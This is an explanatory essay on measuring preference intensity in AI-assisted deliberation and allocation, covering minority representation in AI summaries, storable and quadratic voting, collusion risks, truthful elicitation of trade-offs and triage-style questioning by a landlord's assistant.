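Suppose 100 residents want a list of five statements. The method assigns each resident to one statement, with 20 residents per statement. It guarantees that no other possible statement would get at least 7 out of 10 from 20 residents who each rated their assigned statement below 7. The same holds for every other score in place of 7. Fish and colleagues call this guarantee balanced justified representation.

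To provide this guarantee, the method first asks the model for the statement that the least satisfied member of a group of 20 residents would rate highest. It adds that statement to the list, sets those 20 residents aside and repeats the process with the rest. The proof assumes that the model finds the best statements and predicts people's ratings accurately, so errors by a real model weaken the guarantee.

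This gives minorities a stronger guarantee than the Habermas Machine does, but the guarantee depends on their size. Twelve residents of a street that floods would be too few to qualify for a statement on a list of five, but they would qualify on a list of ten, where each statement needs only ten people. The ratings help to decide which statement suits a group, but 20 people with a mild shared interest have the same claim to a statement as 20 who fear for their homes. A list also doesn't settle what to do, so five flatmates who publish three opinions about quiet hours still need to choose one rule.

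### What AI summaries leave out

Public consultations often produce more text than officials can read, so officials may use a language model to summarize it. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how well such summaries cover minority opinions. They collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives, and asked each person whether their view differed from most people's. They then had several language models summarize the opinions.

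The summaries represented self-described minorities less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for the question about AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, and the average gaps for these were 0.03 and 0.04. The gap almost vanished when they picked people at random instead. The scores came from a model they had trained on human ratings, and these scores correlated only moderately with people's judgments (about 0.48), so the size of the gaps is less certain than their direction.

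The two kinds of minority shared less than 10 per cent of their members. One person made an unusual link between tariffs and conversations about race but didn't consider the view a minority one. Another said they used AI to talk about post-traumatic stress because they felt alone and unsupported. They felt different from most people, although many others had also mentioned using AI for support.

Neither method measures how much people care. Some people who described themselves as being in the minority were unsure, such as one who wanted more data before judging the tariffs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that summaries may leave out these people's views because they write less confidently or clearly. If so, the views of someone who feels strongly but writes hesitantly could also be left out.

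First-hand experience is often the best evidence of what is at stake, but language models rarely include it in the comments they write. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on proposed American regulations. It then asked several models how 558 sets of proposals should change, and compared the models' points with those in real comments. The AI figures below come mainly from gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

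| Kind of point | Share of points in human comments | Share of points in AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Based on experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Based on values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| About procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Asks for the proposal to be modified | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Opposes the proposal outright | 30.4% | 5.1% |

A model has no experiences to report and shouldn't invent any. The drop in outright opposition matters more for minorities that care strongly. A worker who thinks a rule will get someone killed may want the agency to withdraw it, but the AI comment is likely to suggest better wording.

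Telling the models to write as a labour union or another interested party didn't help much. Three-quarters of the points in real union comments were about safety, compared with 6 per cent of the models' points. Giving GPT-5 relevant facts from other human comments helped more, raising the share of its points that a real commenter had also made from 18.1 to 24.7 per cent. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lacked information about what these groups wanted to say, rather than instructions to speak for them.

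These models were writing from scratch, so the results don't show that a mediator would delete a worker's story it was given. They do suggest that officials shouldn't ask a chatbot to imagine the public's objections instead of asking people directly. Someone who has a chatbot write their comment should also tell it what happened to them, because it is unlikely on its own to ask the agency to imagine an injury such as a crushed hand.

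### Is agreement the right goal?

Even a mediator that reads every story may leave out the specifics to win support. The flatmates could all endorse the statement "We value both rest and a sociable home," but the early risers would still not know whether they could sleep at ten. The Habermas Machine's designers warn that seeking approval from much larger groups might lead to short, bland statements.

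Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the ethics of technology, makes a broader objection in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*. He argues that disagreements and emotional responses help people understand the values behind each other's positions. People who deal only with a machine miss these encounters, and he fears the result will be a "consensus machine". He also notes that the experiments measured agreement but not whether participants came to respect or trust each other. On this view, the late risers could learn something from an early riser's anger that a well-worded compromise would hide.

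The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* warns that ranking comments by their support across groups could make moderate comments more visible and leave people with other views unrepresented when the groups are the political left and right. *Computing Consensus*, an article about the makers of Polis, argues that technologists who promise to save democracy with AI also promote a particular idea of what democracy is.

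Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view. It can describe a range of opinions. "Three of us want midnight and two of us can't sleep through the noise" would do this. People may endorse such a statement because they think the process was fair, even though they still disagree. Common ground can also mean agreeing on the facts that a later decision should consider. They add that the machine gave dissenters more than their proportional weight.

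This answers the charge that the machine must hide disagreement, but it doesn't guarantee that a statement will include a deep objection. A weight of 0.36 measures how far a statement moves along a line between yes and no. A statement could propose half past eleven, which is closer to what the early risers want, without mentioning that they get up at 4:30. Sætra's concern about trust also remains, although meeting in person is difficult for people who find it hard to show anger to someone more powerful.

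Zaghouani suggests some practical ways to keep deep objections visible. Each draft would include a line naming the conflicts it leaves unresolved, and participants could ask which contributions had shaped a particular phrase. The system would also score each draft by how well it covers minority groups, giving more weight to groups that are small, have distinctive concerns or have had their concerns marked as important by participants:

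coverage of minorities = sum of (group's weight × how closely the draft matches its views) ÷ sum of the weights

Suppose one minority has a weight of 3 and another a weight of 1. A draft that matches the first minority's views by 0.4 and the second's by 0.9 scores (3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.9) ÷ 4 = 0.53. A draft that matches them by 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.73, so the system would rank it higher. Unlike Polis's formula, this one lets a minority gain influence by caring more.

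The proposed design still needs testing, and its weak point is the importance mark. Groups can mark a concern as important without giving anything up, and if every group marks all its concerns, the weights again depend only on how small a group is and how unusual its concerns are.

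## Can people be asked how much they care in a way that is hard to fake?

Making people give something up can produce more honest answers about how much they care. A group that can mark every concern as important has no reason to be selective, but if it can mark only two out of ten, its choices reveal something about its priorities. An assistant can also ask about facts that somebody could check, such as the temperature in a bedroom.

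### One bonus vote

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes for groups that have several decisions to make. Everyone gets the same number of votes and chooses where to use them. In a simple version, each person has an ordinary vote on every issue and one bonus vote to use on whichever issue they choose.

Suppose the five flatmates have to vote on quiet hours, overnight guests and the cleaning rota. The two early risers use their bonus votes on quiet hours, and the three late risers, who care more about guests, use theirs on guests. The later start to quiet hours loses 4 to 3, although it would have won an ordinary vote 3 to 2. It would also have passed, 5 to 4, if two of the late risers had used their bonus votes on quiet hours instead.

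*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) shows that the same idea works for many kinds of decision. The method links many similar decisions and limits how often each person can claim to feel strongly. Someone who usually feels strongly about half of all issues must say so about exactly half. If there were only one decision, everybody would claim to feel strongly about it, but when there are many, anyone who calls a mild preference strong must also call a strong one mild.

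Suppose two friends disagree about which film to see on Friday and where to eat on Saturday. One cares more about the film and the other about the meal. Each values getting their way at 2 on the issue they care about more and at 1 on the other. If they toss a coin for each decision, each gets 1.5 on average. If each decides the issue they care about more, each gets 2. This works without anyone having to judge whether one friend's 2 is bigger than the other's.

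A quota sometimes forces honest people to misreport. If people are equally likely to feel strongly or mildly about each issue, a quota of half will make them misreport about 19 per cent of the time with four decisions, but only about 4 per cent with 100. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the share of forced lies shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a definition in the original paper, but the theorem still holds.

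The proof assumes that the decisions are independent and that the system has accurate information about how often each person feels strongly. Neither assumption is likely to hold in a block of flats, where one broken boiler can give a tenant five urgent problems in a week.

### Paying the square

Quadratic voting lets people show that they care a lot about one issue and nearly as much about another, which they can't do with a single bonus vote. They buy votes with credits, and *n* votes on an issue cost *n*² credits, so the first vote costs 1 credit, the second costs 3 more and the third costs another 5.

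*Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) describes a version in which people pay for votes with money, which the system later returns to the participants as a group. Other versions give everyone the same number of artificial credits so that rich people can't buy more votes.

The square makes people buy votes in proportion to how much they care. Suppose each vote raises a person's chance of winning by a small amount *p*, winning is worth *v* to them, and each credit would be worth *c* if they spent it on something else. Buying *n* votes then brings them:

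net gain = *pvn* − *cn*²

The net gain is highest when *n* = *pv*/2*c*, so someone who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes. If *n* votes cost *n* credits, the net gain would be (*pv* − *c*)*n*, and people would buy either no votes or as many as they could afford.

In the flatmates' case, each late riser would gain 1 from later quiet hours and each early riser would lose 3. The three late risers each spend 1 credit on 1 vote, and the two early risers each spend 9 credits on 3 votes. The change fails 6 to 3, which is the right result if the aim is to do the most good overall.

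This works only if the credits have another use. If quiet hours were the only issue and everyone had 9 credits, the late risers would have no reason to save any. All five voters would buy 3 votes each, and the change would pass 9 to 6, the same outcome as in an ordinary vote.

Suppose instead that each flatmate has 14 credits to spend across all three house rules. The table shows what happens if a late riser exaggerates how much they care about quiet hours.

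| | Quiet hours | Guests | Cleaning rota | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What winning is worth to the late riser | 1 | 3 | 2 | |
| Honest votes | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 9 + 4 = 14 |
| Votes when exaggerating | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 |

If every vote is equally likely to matter, multiplying the votes on each issue by what winning that issue is worth to the voter gives a total of 14 for the honest votes and 11 for the exaggerated ones. The exaggerator has given up influence over guests and cleaning to gain influence over an issue they hardly care about. RadicalxChange, which promotes the method, says on its *Quadratic Voting* page that "shouting" about one issue leaves people less voice for others.

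Someone who knows how the others will vote can still gain by exaggerating. If all five flatmates agree about guests, votes on that issue won't change the result, so a late riser can safely move theirs to quiet hours. Lalley and Weyl proved their main result for large populations, so it may not hold for a flat of five.

### Four California propositions

In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) tested both methods on 647 Californians. Participants said how they would vote on four real proposals, about bilingual education, immigration, teachers' tenure and public borrowing. They then divided 100 points among the proposals to show how important each was to them.

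About half of the participants then received a bonus vote. The others used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could cast either four ordinary votes, three votes worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each, or one worth 2. To give people a reason to choose carefully, the researchers promised $250 to an organization supporting any proposal that passed.

Neither method changed the result on any proposal. The researchers therefore simulated 10,000 elections for each method by repeatedly drawing voters from their samples. The minority won on at least one proposal in about 35 per cent of the elections with bonus votes and 30 per cent of those with quadratic voting.

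The researchers scored each voting method on a scale where 0 means deciding at random and 100 means always choosing the side with more importance points. Bonus votes scored 85, compared with 71 for majority voting in the same sample. Quadratic voting scored 98, compared with 94 for majority voting in its sample. The differences were not statistically significant, so these gains are uncertain.

Some minority victories also made the overall result worse. This happened in 11 per cent of the bonus-vote elections that had a minority victory, and in 31 per cent of the quadratic ones, partly because people concentrated their votes too much. Forty per cent chose the single strongest vote, although only 24 per cent should have, given the importance they attached to each issue. An assistant could warn people about this before they vote.

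Such a system can help even if people don't use it perfectly. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey found in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* that groups in laboratory tests did almost as well as theory predicted, even though the players did not find the best strategies. It seems to have been enough that players used more votes on the decisions they cared about more.

### Do the credits measure anything?

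Surveys usually ask people to choose from a scale, such as "strongly against" to "strongly in favour", and people can choose the strongest answer every time. *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) compared such a scale with a quadratic survey in which respondents had 100 credits to spend on ten American policy proposals. The figures below come from separate groups of about 1,000 people, except those for strong answers, which come from a third group that completed both surveys.

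| | Rating scale | Quadratic survey |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed it | 68% | 65% |
| Average time spent answering | 102 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Average number of revisions | 1 | 5 |
| People giving strong answers on at least eight proposals | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Average rating of the experience, out of 10 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

The extra revisions suggest people thought about their priorities, though some may only have been trying to make their votes fit the credits they had. Some respondents seem to have bought a vote on an issue they were neutral about just to use up leftover credits. The study also used software from the company that designed both surveys, so independent evidence is useful.

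*Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) tested whether survey answers matched what people did. The study randomly assigned 3,551 Americans to a rating scale, a rating scale plus a question about personal importance, or a quadratic survey. Respondents then decided how much of a possible $100 lottery prize to donate to groups campaigning on guns or immigration. Four months later, some also had the chance to write to their senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

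Quadratic answers predicted the donations better than the plain rating scale. In the later tasks, the difference in behaviour between people at the two ends of the scale was at least twice as large with the quadratic survey as with the plain rating scale. This may be partly because few people reach the ends of a quadratic scale, and those who do are unusual. Adding the importance question to the rating scale increased the difference by at most 50 per cent. The researchers could not clearly tell whether the quadratic survey or the scale with the extra question predicted behaviour better in the later tasks, so an assistant that needs a simple method could reasonably start by asking how important an issue is.

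The size of the budget matters too. Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) describes experiments in which people said how much of a $35 prize they would donate to various causes. Quadratic answers matched the donations better than ratings did, and medium and large budgets worked better than small ones.

These survey experiments show that a budget can separate people who care from people who merely agree. They are weaker evidence about deliberate exaggeration, because the answers did not decide anything the respondents wanted. Donations are also an imperfect standard, since someone short of money may keep the prize however much they care about guns.

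Better information about people's feelings may not change decisions either. Bassetti, Chen and Dias, in *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, gave Brisbane councillors the results of either rating scales or quadratic surveys of residents. The councillors' votes followed residents' opinions about equally closely in both cases. The pilot was small, and the researchers point out that councillors may distrust surveys or vote with their party.

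### Running out of credits

Quadratic voting becomes tiring when there are many issues. Colorado's House of Representatives used it in 2019 to consider 107 bills, and a Taiwanese competition used it for 136 proposals. In *Organize, Then Vote*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make long surveys easier by having people sort the options into positive, neutral and negative before spending credits. In a study of 41 people, those who sorted first spent longer on each option and moved around the list less. In the experiment by Cavaillé and colleagues, 6 per cent of people dropped out of the quadratic survey, compared with 1 per cent for the other surveys.

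A budget also understates the problems of people who have many serious ones. Suppose two tenants have 36 credits each. One has a single problem and spends all 36 credits on it, which buys 6 votes. The other has four equally bad problems and spends 9 credits on each, which buys 3 votes per problem. Each of the second tenant's problems then looks half as important as the first tenant's, although the second tenant is much worse off. Comparing people's messages with their own usual tone has a similar weakness.

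Giving the second tenant more credits would help, but the system would first have to establish that the four problems were real. Keeping urgent needs out of the budget makes more sense. Someone who spent their credits on a sprained ankle on Monday should not have to wait longer with a heart attack on Friday. Budgets are better suited to decisions like house rules, which people make together repeatedly and where losing some of them does little harm.

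People can also get around the rising price of votes by cooperating. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) considers two voters who each care about a different project. With 100 credits, each can buy 10 votes for their own project. If they agree to each spend 50 credits on both projects, each project gets 2 × √50, or about 14 votes. A third voter who cares just as much but has no partner can still buy only 10. Overcoming Bias' *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* calls such cooperation the biggest worry about the method, even when everyone starts with the same number of credits. If people's AI agents voted for them, the agents could probably find partners in seconds.

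One person with several accounts can do the same thing alone. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) shows that splitting credits equally among *n* accounts multiplies a person's votes by √*n*. Someone with 100 credits gets 10 votes from one account, but 20 from four accounts with 25 credits each. Five flatmates would notice an extra voter, but a public website would need to check identities to prevent this.

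### What would you give up?

Asking people to divide a budget among issues only works when there are several issues. When someone has only one or two requests, an assistant can instead ask what they would give up to get what they want. It could ask a tenant who has requested a new parking space five days in a row whether they would rather have the space or get their kitchen window repaired this week. If the tenant chooses the window, the parking space is probably less important to them than their five messages suggested.

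Health economists ask a similar question about illness, such as how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with chronic pain. Someone who answers "eight years" values a year with the pain at 0.8 of a healthy year. The question makes people think about the size of a loss, but they can still exaggerate it because they won't actually give up the two years.

Strong feelings are harder to fake when the user has to make a real trade. Suppose a tenant wants a blocked sink repaired today and also wants a new parking space. The assistant asks how many extra days the tenant would wait for the space to get the sink repaired today. It then picks a random number from 1 to 30. If that number is no higher than the tenant's answer, the plumber comes today and the parking request is delayed by the number of days picked. Otherwise, nothing changes.

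If the tenant's true limit is 10 days, the best answer is 10. Saying 20 to sound desperate could lead to a 15-day wait, which the tenant would regret. Saying 5 could mean missing a sink repair in exchange for an 8-day wait, which the tenant would have accepted. The tenant's answer affects whether the trade happens but not its terms, so the tenant gains nothing by lying.

Most tenants would find it odd to gamble over a sink, and nobody should gamble over a gas leak. It would be more practical for the assistant to offer a choice between a plumber today at an unknown time and one on Thursday at a time the tenant chooses. Someone with water all over the floor will probably choose today. But a tenant who would lose a day's pay by waiting at home may choose Thursday even if the leak is serious. Asking people to pay has the same problem, because $50 means much more to some than to others.

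### Fast answers

An assistant could also measure how quickly people choose. People may choose faster when they strongly prefer one option than when they find two options almost equally good. Unlike asking how important something is, this adds no work for the user.

But people may also answer slowly for other reasons. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) uses response time as a sign of mental effort, so a long pause may mean only that the question was hard. *Simple Surveys* (2019) also treats response time as a rough measure of effort, and notes that its participants had a reason to hurry because finishing freed them for other paid work. A person reading in a second language or using a screen reader may take longer regardless of their preferences.

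Even if response time were an accurate measure, it would show how strongly someone prefers one option to another rather than how much is at stake. A daughter choosing between two good nursing homes for her father might take a week because the decision matters so much. Response time is also easy to fake once people know it is being measured, since anyone who has already decided what to say can click quickly.

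### What happens if nobody comes?

When people need help, an assistant can treat strong feeling as a reason to ask questions. The most useful questions are what will happen if nobody acts, how soon, and who will be affected. The answers give the assistant a better idea of a claim's urgency, in Scanlon's sense.

Suppose the caretaker's assistant puts these questions to the four tenants who wrote in winter.

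| Message | What happens if nobody acts | When | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeaking door, in capitals | The door keeps squeaking | Now | The tenant |
| Cold radiator, at the end of a friendly note | The bedroom falls to 12°C | Tonight | A baby |
| Pear tree, mentioned once | A contractor cuts it down | Friday | The tenant and neighbours who sit under it |
| Parking space, requested five times | The tenant walks 200 metres on crutches | In three weeks, after an operation | The tenant |

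The caretaker should see to the radiator first and then call the contractor, because nobody can put the tree back. The parking request comes next. The tenant had a good reason for it but had never mentioned the operation. The door can wait, even though it produced the angriest message.

The questions work less well for the tree. They show that the loss would be permanent, but not how bad it would be. To judge that, the caretaker still has to find out how much the tenants care, perhaps by asking what they would give up to keep the tree.

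Hospitals have long ranked people in this way. Australia's triage scale sets a maximum wait for each category. Under the Emergency Severity Index, which is common in the United States, a nurse first decides whether the patient needs immediate life-saving treatment, and then whether the patient is at high risk, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of test or treatment they will need and checks vital signs such as heart rate.

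An assistant could set a maximum wait, as the Australian scale does. Otherwise, more serious new cases could delay the repair of the squeaking door indefinitely. It could also reassess people while they wait, as triage staff do, since a tenant whose radiator was lukewarm on Monday may have no heating by Wednesday. But a triage nurse can see the patient and take their pulse, while an assistant usually has only the user's word.

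### Checking the answers

Once tenants learn that households with babies get heating sooner, some may falsely claim to have a baby. Photographs offer less protection than they used to, because image generators can produce convincing pictures of mould. A reading from the building's heating system or an engineer's visit is harder to fake.

Demanding proof also hurts honest people. Suppose 100 tenants report that they have no heating, and 20 are lying. If the landlord believes everyone, engineers make 20 wasted visits. If the landlord insists on a photograph of a thermometer and one in ten honest tenants can't provide one, eight households stay cold. When a delay could be dangerous, it is usually better to send help and check the claim on arrival.

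For less serious problems, the landlord could check a random sample. If the landlord checked one report in four, the penalty for lying would have to be more than four times the gain. Penalties that severe would be unfair to tenants who made a mistake, such as reporting a smell from the drains as a gas leak.

The assistant can introduce false facts too. If a tenant writes that the room is freezing and the little one is coughing, the assistant might record that an infant has a chest infection. A leading question such as "Is anyone's health at risk?" may also prompt some people to say yes when no one's is. The assistant could begin with an open question, then show the tenant what it has recorded and ask for corrections.

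Answers to questions about who will be affected can reveal a pregnancy, an illness or a debt that the user would rather keep private. The parking tenant shouldn't have to tell a landlord about a hip operation. It would be enough to say that they will have trouble walking from a certain date, and a clinic could confirm that without giving a diagnosis. But the less detail the assistant collects, the harder it is to detect a false claim.

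Some users will also abandon a long interview. If 5 per cent give up at each question, about a quarter will never finish six questions. Those who stop are likely to include people who are ill, exhausted or writing in an unfamiliar language, and some of them will have the most at stake. The assistant should therefore ask as little as it can and look up the rest, such as the weather forecast and the number of failed repairs. It can also accept a voice message or let a relative answer. If a tenant reports a cold radiator and then stops replying, the assistant should ask the caretaker to call the tenant before it moves the case down the list.
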